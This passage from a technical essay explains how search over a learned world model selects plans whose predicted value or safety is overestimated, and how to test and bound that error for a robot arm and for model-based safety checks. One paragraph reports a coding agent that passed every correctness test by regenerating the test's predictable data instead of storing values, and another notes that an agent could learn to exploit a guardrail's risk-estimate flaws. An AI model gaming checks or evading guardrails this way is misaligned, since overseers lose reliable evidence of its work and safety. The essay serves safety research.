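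Learning the rule on one part of the records and evaluating it on another reduced the bias by 58% to 92%. However, this measures how well the learning procedure does on average, not the value of the single rule learned from all the records. Seven of the eight settings used the same people's characteristics with different simulated outcomes, so the eight results are not independent.

Li also replaced the known probabilities with estimated ones. The share of test settings in which weighting alone was off by more than 10% rose from 6% to between 37% and 63%, while the doubly robust estimates barely changed. Operators who steer an arm by hand do not choose actions at random with known probabilities, so weights computed from their recordings would always be estimates.

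### Correcting for having picked the winner

Some methods use only the estimates and correct for the selection of the highest one. Hoff and Tokdar (2025), in *Selective and marginal selective inference for exceptional groups*, analyse the confidence intervals of Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey. Each interval is calculated by treating the highest estimate as a draw from a normal distribution cut off below the second-highest, since a lower estimate would not have been selected. The interval's lower end is the true value at which an estimate this high or higher would have a 2.5% chance, and its upper end is the true value at which an estimate this low or lower would have a 2.5% chance.

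Suppose the winning plan has a predicted value of 80 and the noise has a standard deviation of 2. If the runner-up's predicted value is 74, the corrected interval is about 76 to 84, the same as the uncorrected one. If the runner-up's predicted value is 79.8, the corrected interval is about 6 to 82, because a much worse plan could also have come out barely ahead.

Hoff and Tokdar proved that any interval with exactly 95% coverage for each option that might win, whatever the true values, has infinite average width. Finite intervals are possible if the coverage only has to hold on average over the possible winners. In their example, a county superintendent who uses test scores to identify a weak school may accept an average guarantee, but that school's staff would want one that holds for their school.

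*Optimizer's Information Criterion* (Iyengar, Lam and Wang, 2023) corrects the forecast with a formula for its expected bias. For example, the number x with the smallest average squared distance to n measurements is their mean. If the measurements have variance σ², the expected average squared distance from x is σ²(1 − 1/n) for the old measurements but σ²(1 + 1/n) for new ones. Using the old average to forecast the new one therefore gives a value that is too low by 2σ²/n in expectation, and the correction adds this amount.

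The criterion extends this to much more general decisions, including ones with constraints. It requires solving the optimization problem only once, while leaving out each record in turn requires solving it once more for each record. In a test with 40 investments and 100 records, the criterion tracked the true cost closely enough to find the best setting of a caution parameter. The raw average was too optimistic, and five-fold cross-validation was too pessimistic because each round used fewer records to choose its decision.

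Both corrections assume that the estimate for any option fixed in advance is right on average. The criterion also needs independent samples of the conditions the decision will face and a known formula for the decision's value under each. For a robot arm, that formula isn't known, and the world model is trained to approximate it. Plan 10, the fast swing, had a predicted value of 91, and the runner-up had 79. With noise of 2 points, the corrected interval is about 87 to 95, but the true value is 54.

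### Limiting the error along the plan's path

Sengupta's theorem confirms a model's ranking of two policies when the predicted lead exceeds the errors along their paths, even if those errors are biased. The simulated test used programs that could make up to three queries about five hidden bits before guessing a label. Models fitted to data from the right source ranked one policy above another in 772 cases. The theorem confirmed 452 of these rankings, all correctly, while a cruder bound based on the total error over all cases confirmed 275.

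Those 452 confirmations used the true errors, which are known only in a simulation. The next table shows the results when the errors were estimated from data, and when the model was trained on data from the wrong source.

| How the error was measured | Confirmed out of 772 (right source) | Confirmed out of 565 (wrong source) |
|---|---|---|
| From the true model | 452 | 132 |
| From held-out data, no safety margin | 371 | 100, four of them wrongly |
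| From as much validation data as training data, with a margin | 100 | 0 |
| From eight times as much, with a margin | 244 | 60 |

The held-out data came from the same source as the training data, so testing on it could not detect that the source was wrong. The validation data in the last two rows came from the true source, and none of the confirmations in those rows were wrong.

The numbers in those rows are low because of the safety margin. A policy in this small task could depend on 296 different probability distributions, and the margins must hold for all of them at once with 95% confidence. For a distribution with m validation records, the margin is √(2 log(2 × 296/0.05)/m). With 1,000 records this is 0.14, which allows for about 7% of the probability being misplaced. The number of distributions rises quickly with the number of questions, and a robot that works from camera images would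 almost never see the same state twice.

Sengupta also tested a pessimistic rule, which subtracts each policy's error limit from its predicted value and picks the policy with the highest result. The rule helped when the training data came from the wrong source, but it did worse than choosing by predicted value alone on small samples from the right source. If the validation records contained the answers to all the questions, replaying each policy on them, which amounts to carrying it out, led to better choices than the rule did.

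### An audit of real candidate pools

Gui and colleagues checked how often the top scores are misleading in practice. They used a public collection of questions, each with 32 answers marked correct or incorrect. Thirteen reward models scored the answers on five tasks, which gave 65 combinations of model and task. For each combination, the researchers calculated the *tail excess*, the share of correct answers among the four highest-scoring answers minus the share among all 32. A negative tail excess means that a question's four highest-scoring answers are correct less often than answers picked at random.

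They split the questions in half. If the tail excess in one half was negative, they chose the N from 1 to 32 that gave the most correct answers in that half and tested it on the other. They then swapped the halves and repeated the procedure. Choosing and testing N on the same questions would have made the chosen N look better than it was.

The tail excess was negative in only six of the 65 combinations, all of them in writing code. In those six, limiting N gave 9 percentage points more correct answers than best-of-32. More searching helped at first and then did clear harm in only one of the six. In four others, a single random answer was better than any search. The incorrect programs with top scores looked more polished than other incorrect programs. They were longer and more likely to be valid code with a written description.

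Ordinary ranking accuracy predicted where a limit on N would help almost as well as the tail excess did. Its AUROC was 0.97, compared with 0.98 for the tail excess, a difference that could be due to chance. The six failing combinations had ranking accuracies of 39% to 54%, about what guessing would achieve. The answers came from 2024 language models, so the rarity of failures is weak evidence about current systems.

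A pool of K marked answers shows the result of best-of-N for every N up to K, but not for larger N. A fault too rare to show up in the pool can still determine the result of a much larger search.

### Why a measurement expires

A measured error applies only to the combination of model, scoring rule, search and source of candidates that was tested. A stronger search finds plans that the tested one did not. A new scoring rule, such as one that rewards speed instead of precision, makes other plans score highest. Retraining the model also leads the search to different plans.

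Smaller changes, such as a different answering model or input format, can also affect the results. One reward model in the audit had a tail excess on code of +13 percentage points for answers from Llama 3 and −13 points for answers from Claude 3 Haiku. In another test by Gui and colleagues, a reward model scored the same answers to mathematics problems in two formats. When it received the question and answer in the usual format, more searching did no clear harm. When it received only the answer, in the place where a user's message normally goes, best-of-256 gave 6 percentage points fewer correct answers than best-of-4.

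Developers also weaken a test when they use it to choose which version to release. Suppose they try 20 versions of a robot arm's software, each with a true failure rate of 1%, and test each one in 300 runs. Any one version has a 4.9% chance of showing no failures, but there is a 63% chance that at least one of the 20 will. If they release that version and report its clean record, they understate its failure rate because they searched over the test scores. They can avoid this by testing the selected version again in new situations.

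New situations do not help if they come from too narrow a set. If developers repeatedly fix whatever fails in ten test kitchens, the system's remaining faults may all appear in other kitchens.

### A test plan for the robot arm

Suppose the arm will use best-of-1,000, and its owner wants to be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of its chosen plans fail. Before the first run, the tester fixes the versions of the model and scoring rule, the source of the candidate plans, the range of kitchens, and the definition of a failure. Here a failure is a result more than 20 points below the prediction, or any contact with the jar. The tester replaces the glass jar with a plastic one of the same shape and weight.

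The tester first compares search strengths. In each of 100 random situations, the arm carries out the plans chosen by best-of-100, best-of-1,000 and best-of-10,000. It also carries out the plan that a human operator would use, because predicted values alone cannot reveal regret. The results might look like this:

| Plan | Average predicted value | Average true value | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
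| Best-of-100 | 78 | 76 | +2 |
| Best-of-1,000 | 84 | 79 | +5 |
| Best-of-10,000 | 90 | 75 | +15 |
| Operator's plan | 73 | 74 | −1 |

If the difference between two plans in the same situation has a standard deviation of 10 points, each average difference has a standard error of 1 point. The fall from 79 to 75 is then four standard errors, so the owner should not strengthen the search. With CEM, the tester would also carry out plans from earlier rounds to measure the adversarial rate.

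The main test uses best-of-1,000 in new situations. The tester could require no failures in 300 runs, but an arm with a true failure rate of 0.1% would fail that test 26% of the time. Allowing one failure in 473 runs gives the same 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, and that arm would pass 92% of the time. The tester has to choose between these rules in advance, because extending a 300-run test to 473 runs after a single failure raises the chance of passing an arm with a 1% failure rate from 4.9% to 7.5%.

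The test stops at the second failure, because the arm can no longer pass, or at any event that endangers a person. Otherwise it continues for all 473 runs, even if the early results look good. At one run per minute, the full test and the 400 comparison runs together take about 15 hours.

The tester should report:

- the number of runs and failures, with the upper limit on the failure rate;
- the average error with its standard error, and the largest single error;
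- the results at all three search strengths and for the operator's plans;
- how many earlier versions went through the same test, and whether anyone skipped a chosen plan;
- the versions, search settings and kitchens that the result covers.

If the main test confirms an average error of 5 points, the owner can subtract 5 from the predicted values when forecasting the arm's average results. The prediction for an individual plan can still be off by much more.

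## What a safety check made on a model can support

A *safety check* is a test or proof, made on a world model, that a plan stays within stated limits. The owner of the robot arm might use one to make sure that no plan breaks the jar. The check relies on the model's predictions, so the same prediction error that led the search to choose a plan can also lead the check to pass it.

### From the model to the world

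*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) divides such a check into three parts. The *world model* describes how the system's actions affect the world. The *safety specification* states mathematically which effects are acceptable. The *verifier* proves that, according to the world model, the system meets the specification, or it proves an upper bound on the probability that the system does not. For the arm, the model predicts the force on the jar, the specification might allow at most 10 newtons, and the verifier finds the highest force the model predicts at any point in the plan.

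Let F(a) be the highest real force during plan a, and F̂(a) the highest predicted force. The verifier establishes that F̂(a) ≤ 10, but the owner wants to know that F(a) ≤ 10. To get from one to the other, the owner needs a further premise:

F(a) − F̂(a) ≤ 10 − F̂(a).

The model must not underestimate the force of this plan by more than the margin below the limit. If the model predicts 9.5 newtons and is 1 newton too low, the arm exceeds the limit even though the proof is correct. A better verifier cannot establish this condition, because the verifier only examines F̂.

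Dalrymple and colleagues require the model to cover every effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, to err on the side of caution. They also state that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a plan that is provably safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. For ε = 0.001 and 100 steps, this is 90%. But ε has to hold for the steps of that particular plan. If 0.001 is an average over recorded movements, and the model is wrong 50 times as often on the movements the search picks, the error probability is 0.05 per step and the guarantee drops to 0.6%.

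Some object that the world is too complex to model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that a model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but doing so does not stop a search from picking plans for which they are false.

Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, describe the same problem in software and add another. They call the difference between the model and the world the *model gap*, and the difference between the written requirements and what people want the *requirement gap*. In one example, a coding agent had to speed up a program that stores values and returns them on request. The agent made it six times faster by regenerating the test's predictable values instead of storing them, and the program passed every correctness test. The test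 data were unlike real data, which is a model gap, and nobody had specified that the program must store what users give it, which is a requirement gap. A formal proof closes neither gap, so a proof about the arm's force on the jar would not cover a plan that spills the cup.

### One unsafe plan in ten thousand

Suppose a planner proposes a million plans, of which 1% are unsafe. The check passes all 990,000 safe plans and wrongly passes 1% of the 10,000 unsafe ones, or 100 plans. If the arm carried out a passed plan picked at random on each run, the plan would be unsafe in about one run in 9,900.

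Now suppose a search compares 10,000 passed plans and returns the one with the highest predicted value. If the wrongly passed plans always score highest, the search returns an unsafe plan whenever there is at least one among the 10,000. The probability of this is

1 − (1 − 0.000101)^10,000 = 64%.

The check is as accurate as before, but the risk is about 6,300 times higher. Running the check after the search does not help, because a planner that tries proposals from the highest score down and stops at the first one that passes will return the same plan.

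The result depends on how the scores relate to the check's mistakes. In the second row of the table, all scores are normally distributed with the same spread, and the plans the check wrongly passed score two standard deviations higher on average.

| Scores of wrongly passed plans | Unsafe choice, 100 passed plans | 10,000 passed plans | 100,000 passed plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the highest | 1.0% | 64% | 99.996% |
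| Two standard deviations higher on average | 0.3% | 4% | 10% |
| Unrelated to the check's mistakes | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Always the lowest | practically 0 | practically 0 | practically 0 |

If the scores are unrelated to the check's mistakes, a larger search adds no risk. If the wrongly passed plans score lowest, searching for the best score is safer than choosing a passed plan at random. This could happen if the scoring rule rewards speed and the check mainly misses slow plans in which the arm leans on the jar.

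The relation for plan 10, the fast swing past the jar, is probably close to the top row. If the model wrongly predicts that the arm will clear the jar, that error both gives the plan a high score and lets it pass the check. Dangerous shortcuts often save time or effort, so a model that misses the danger will tend to rate them highly.

### A second check

A second check helps to the extent that it catches what the first one misses. Dalrymple and colleagues describe the ideal case, in which two components fail independently, each at most once in n cases, so both fail together at most once in n² cases.

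In the next table, each of two checks wrongly passes 1% of unsafe plans, and the arm carries out only plans that pass both. Unsafe plans that pass both always score highest. When the checks' errors are related, the second check also passes 30% of the plans that the first one wrongly passed.

| Second check | Unsafe share of passed plans | Unsafe choice, 10,000 passed plans | Unsafe choice, 1 million passed plans |
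|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the same model and makes the same errors | 1 in 9,900 | 64% | practically 100% |
| Uses another model with related errors | 1 in 33,000 | 26% | practically 100% |
| Makes independent errors | 1 in 990,000 | 1% | 64% |

Even an independent check only postpones the problem. It allows a search 100 times as large at the same risk.

Models with the same design or the same gaps in their data share a bias, so two checks that look independent may not be. Krentsel and colleagues similarly point out that adding AI agents to review software does not remove the risk if they all work from the same incomplete documents. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a guardrail that estimates the probability that an action will cause harm and blocks the action if the estimate is too high. The paper suggests that a second instance of the same system could guard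 the first. Unless the two instances differ in their data or design, this arrangement is close to the first row of the table.

Two checks are more likely to fail independently if they use different physical evidence, such as a camera and a radar that both look for obstacles. But a tester still has to measure how often they fail together. To show with 95% confidence that the second check misses at most 1% of the unsafe plans the first one misses, the tester needs about 300 plans that the first check wrongly passed, and the second check must catch all of them. If the first check misses 1% of unsafe plans, the tester has to run it on about 30,000 unsafe plans to find those 300.

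### Checks that share the planner's model

Some robots use a *latent safety filter*, a program that overrides an action if the world model predicts that the action will lead to failure. The filter is called "latent" because it works on the model's compressed representation rather than on camera images. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) shows how such a filter can inherit the model's errors. In an unfamiliar situation, the model predicted that the robot would move instantly from the point of failure to a safe state. Filters trained on such predictions miss new kinds of failure and even some known ones.

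The compressed code can also omit information the filter needs. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) notes that a safe state and an unsafe one can have the same code. The filter must then treat them alike, so it either blocks a safe action or allows an unsafe one. In one existing design, developers add safety labels to the world model's training, and the planner and the filter use the same code. Training on these labels may preserve more of the relevant information, but it does not make the filter's errors independent of the planner's.

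A planner can break safety limits even when it has exact distances to them, if its model predicts the motion wrongly. *Cross-entropy optimization with prioritized constraints* (2026) tested a version of CEM that had to reach a goal while avoiding an obstacle and staying inside a square workspace. When the estimated distances to these limits contained errors, the planner became too cautious. When the distances were exact but the planner's model had an 80% error in speed, the planner reached the goal but broke the limits in three of five runs. Five runs are too few to estimate a failure rate.

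### Why a limit pushes the search to the edge

Suppose faster plans earn more points but press harder on the jar, and that without a limit the search would pick a plan with a predicted force above 10 newtons. If predicted force is limited to 10 newtons, the search will usually pick a plan almost exactly at the limit, because a plan further below it could go faster. Even a small underestimate then means that the actual force exceeds the limit. If the model is as likely to underestimate the force as to overestimate it, about half of these plans are unsafe. The share can be higher because the search favors plans whose force the model underestimates, since they can go faster for the same predicted force.

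Thind, Liang and colleagues measured this effect on three simulated systems in *Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions* (2026). A methane reactor had to produce a minimum amount of benzene, the Williams–Otto chemical plant had to maintain a minimum product flow, and Hanoi's water network had to keep a minimum pressure at every junction. A learned model predicted whether each design or setting would meet its limit, and an optimizer searched for the best one predicted to meet it.

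The researchers also tried the usual safety margin, from a method called *conformal prediction*. The method measures the model's errors on random inputs and sets the margin so that about 90% of them are smaller. As intended, the margin covered 89% to 94% of the errors on new random inputs, but it hardly helped with the decisions that the optimizer returned.

| System | Decisions that broke the limit, no margin | With the 90% margin |
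|---|---|---|
| Methane reactor | 48.8% | 48.5% |
| Williams–Otto plant | 36.6% | 35.2% |
| Hanoi water network | 50.7% | 48.5% |

In a further test of 30 runs, the margin covered at least 89.5% of random inputs in every run, but as few as 17% of the returned decisions. To check whether the model was just worse near the limit, the researchers tested random inputs as close to the limit as the returned decisions were. In almost every run, the margin covered more of these inputs than of the returned decisions, by 12 to 70 percentage points. Most of the loss of coverage therefore came from the optimizer's choice.

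An example adapted from their proof shows why a larger margin may not help. A machine has two dials, u and v, each of which runs from 0 to 1, and it is safe if u + v ≤ 1. The model ignores u and requires only v ≤ 1, so it underestimates the total by u. A margin of 0.9 covers this error on 90% of random settings and limits the search to v ≤ 0.1. If every task rewards high settings of both dials, the search always returns u = 1 and v = 0.1, for an unsafe total of 1.1. A margin of 0.99 covers the error on 99% of random settings, but the search still chooses u = 1, where the error is 1, and the total of 1.01 is still unsafe.

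Reweighting the random inputs to resemble the returned decisions does not work either. If the returned decisions lie exactly on the boundary of the model's feasible region, a random input has practically no chance of falling there, so the coverage ratio is infinite.

### Sizing a margin from chosen plans

A safety limit needs some margin even without this effect. *A Pareto Dominance Principle for Data-Driven Optimization* (2020) proves that a cost forecast must be deliberately too high if the chance of the actual cost exceeding it is to shrink exponentially as data accumulate. An unbiased forecast of the force on the jar is therefore a poor basis for a safety limit.

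A useful margin has to be based on the model's errors on the plans that the search returns with that margin applied. Suppose the model underestimates the force by no more than 3 newtons on 99% of the plans chosen without a margin. The tester subtracts 3 from the 10-newton limit, so the check accepts only plans with a predicted force of 7 newtons or less. This changes which plans the search returns, and the model may underestimate the force for some of the new ones by 4 newtons, so the tester has to run the search again with the margin in place.

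Thind and colleagues turn this into a procedure:

1. Draw a set of tasks at random and adjust several kinds of margin until they sacrifice the same amount of performance.
2. Run the optimizer with each margin on a second set of tasks, check the returned decisions in an accurate simulator, and keep the margin with the fewest violations.
3. Fix that margin, run the optimizer on a third set of tasks, and accept the margin only if violations are rare enough.

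In their test, they aimed for a violation rate of at most 12%. They accepted a margin if at most 19 of 300 new decisions, or 6.3%, broke the limit. This threshold is stricter than the 12% goal to allow for chance and for testing 40 margins. They then tried 30 of the margins on 200 further tasks each. The 22 accepted margins had violation rates of at most 5%, and the eight rejected ones had rates of 13% to 20%.

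Choosing and confirming one margin took 1,800 simulator runs. The result holds only for tasks drawn the same way and for the same optimizer, run with the same number of starting points.

A constant margin has to be large enough for the plans the model predicts least accurately, so it wastes performance on the others. The researchers therefore also used the errors on returned decisions to fit a correction that tightens the limit more where the model is less accurate. For the same loss of performance, this correction caused no more violations than the alternatives in 57 of 62 comparisons. On the Williams–Otto plant, at the largest loss of performance they tested, 8% of decisions broke the limit with this correction, compared with 20% for a constant margin and 34% for an existing method that scales the margin by the model's estimated error.

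### Premises that would make the inference valid

If the model underestimates the force by at most δ newtons on every plan the search can reach, a check that accepts only predicted forces up to 10 − δ newtons never passes a plan that exceeds the 10-newton safety limit. This holds however the search chooses among those plans, but a low average error does not establish that error bound.

A limit on the model's error for chosen plans is also enough for relying on the safety check, and direct trials can establish one. A limit established this way supports a claim about how often the error exceeds it, but does not guarantee that the error stays within it for every plan.

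*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) assumes instead that the truth is among the theories the check includes. Each theory is a possible world model with a prior probability, which the check updates as data arrive. For any proposed action, each theory gives a probability of harm, and the check uses the highest one among the plausible theories.

A theory counts as plausible if its posterior probability is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and every more probable theory. Suppose the true theory has prior probability p, and the user accepts a risk δ that the guarantee fails. If α is smaller than δp, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the check never underestimates any action's true probability of harm.

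The proof uses 1 divided by the posterior of the true theory. If the data come from that theory, this quantity does not rise on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 1/(δp) is at most δ. If it never does, the posterior of the true theory stays above δp, and hence above α, so the true theory is always among those consulted. Since the guarantee covers all actions at once, a search cannot find an action that violates it, though a search can find actions with large errors when only the average error is known to be low.

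The guarantee can make a system very cautious. Bengio and colleagues tested it on a simulated game with ten actions, in which a reward above a threshold caused an explosion. There were 1,024 equally likely theories, so a 95% guarantee requires an α below about 0.00005. With α close to zero, the check blocked almost every action, and the player earned little. Raising α close to 1 let most actions through, but explosions were frequent.

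The guarantee also fails if no theory is true. If every theory omits the top speed of the arm's joint, as the misspecified model did earlier, all of them could wrongly predict that a fast swing is safe. In practice, a neural network would also have to approximate the probabilities. An agent that proposes actions might learn to exploit flaws in the network's risk estimates, and the researchers list ruling this out as an open problem.

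Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, develop a system that would estimate such probabilities. They argue that training is unlikely to produce a predictor that systematically hides danger. Their guarantee is relative to the posterior, not the real world, and it excludes harm from honest mistakes caused by too little data. They also warn that the predictor may be overconfident on rare queries. It might, for example, wrongly report a negligible risk for one plan in 10,000. A planner that asks about 10,000 plans and carries out the highest-scoring one that passes would then have the same problem as in the screening example.

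### What model-based checks do well

A safety check can be useful even if it uses the same model as the planner. In the screening example, it reduces the unsafe share from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 9,900. If unsafe plans score highest, a search over 100 plans returns an unsafe one 63% of the time without the check and 1% of the time with it. The check also catches dangers that the model predicts but the scoring rule leaves out. For example, if the score depends only on where the cup ends up, a plan that knocks over the jar can score 100, but a check on the predicted force will reject it.

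In narrow, well-understood systems, engineers can also bound the model's error. Dalrymple and colleagues point to hand-written models for aircraft controllers, whose operating conditions are known or controllable. Bounding the error is even easier for software, because a program follows defined rules. Krentsel and colleagues cite seL4, an operating-system kernel, as a real system with a formal proof. Such proofs still rest on assumptions about the hardware. For example, a proof that a program loses no data in a crash may assume that a storage device has saved data before it actually has.

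*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues for extending proofs to learned models and cites research that measures how much accuracy a model loses when it simplifies the world. Such a measurement supports a safety check only if it covers the states that chosen plans reach.

A British research programme that Dalrymple directed has moved towards software. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he names a formally verified firewall as his leading candidate for a first demonstration. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, Ammann confirms cybersecurity as the initial focus and considers timely international agreement on checking powerful AI through verified "gatekeepers" less likely than before. The programme attributes the change to urgency and faster feedback, but software is also where the premise about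 model error is easiest to defend. Ammann expects that as AI automates proofs, trust will come to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will need to audit.

Monitoring can catch some of the remaining errors. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend comparing the model's predictions with what happens and switching to a backup system when the two differ. A backup is needed because some systems, such as a moving car, cannot simply shut down. *When World Models Lie* (2026) proposes estimating the model's errors during operation and adjusting safety estimates to account for them. Both methods need some warning before the harm occurs, which a slow push against the jar may give but a fast swing may not.

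### What a sound safety claim contains

A sound claim states the real-world limit, the search and the situations it covers, and the premise that connects the model to the world, with the evidence for that premise. If the premise is a limit on the error for every reachable plan, the claim should state its size and how someone established it. If the evidence comes from trials of chosen plans, the claim for the arm might read:

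"In kitchens like those in the test, best-of-1,000 with version 3 of the model and a margin of 3 newtons chooses a plan that presses on the jar with more than 10 newtons in fewer than 1% of runs, with 95% confidence. This claim is based on 473 independent runs in new situations, one of which exceeded the limit. Every plan also passed the check on the model, but the claim does not rely on that. The claim covers only this kind of harm, and applies only while the model, the scoring rule, the search, the margin and the range of kitchens stay the same."
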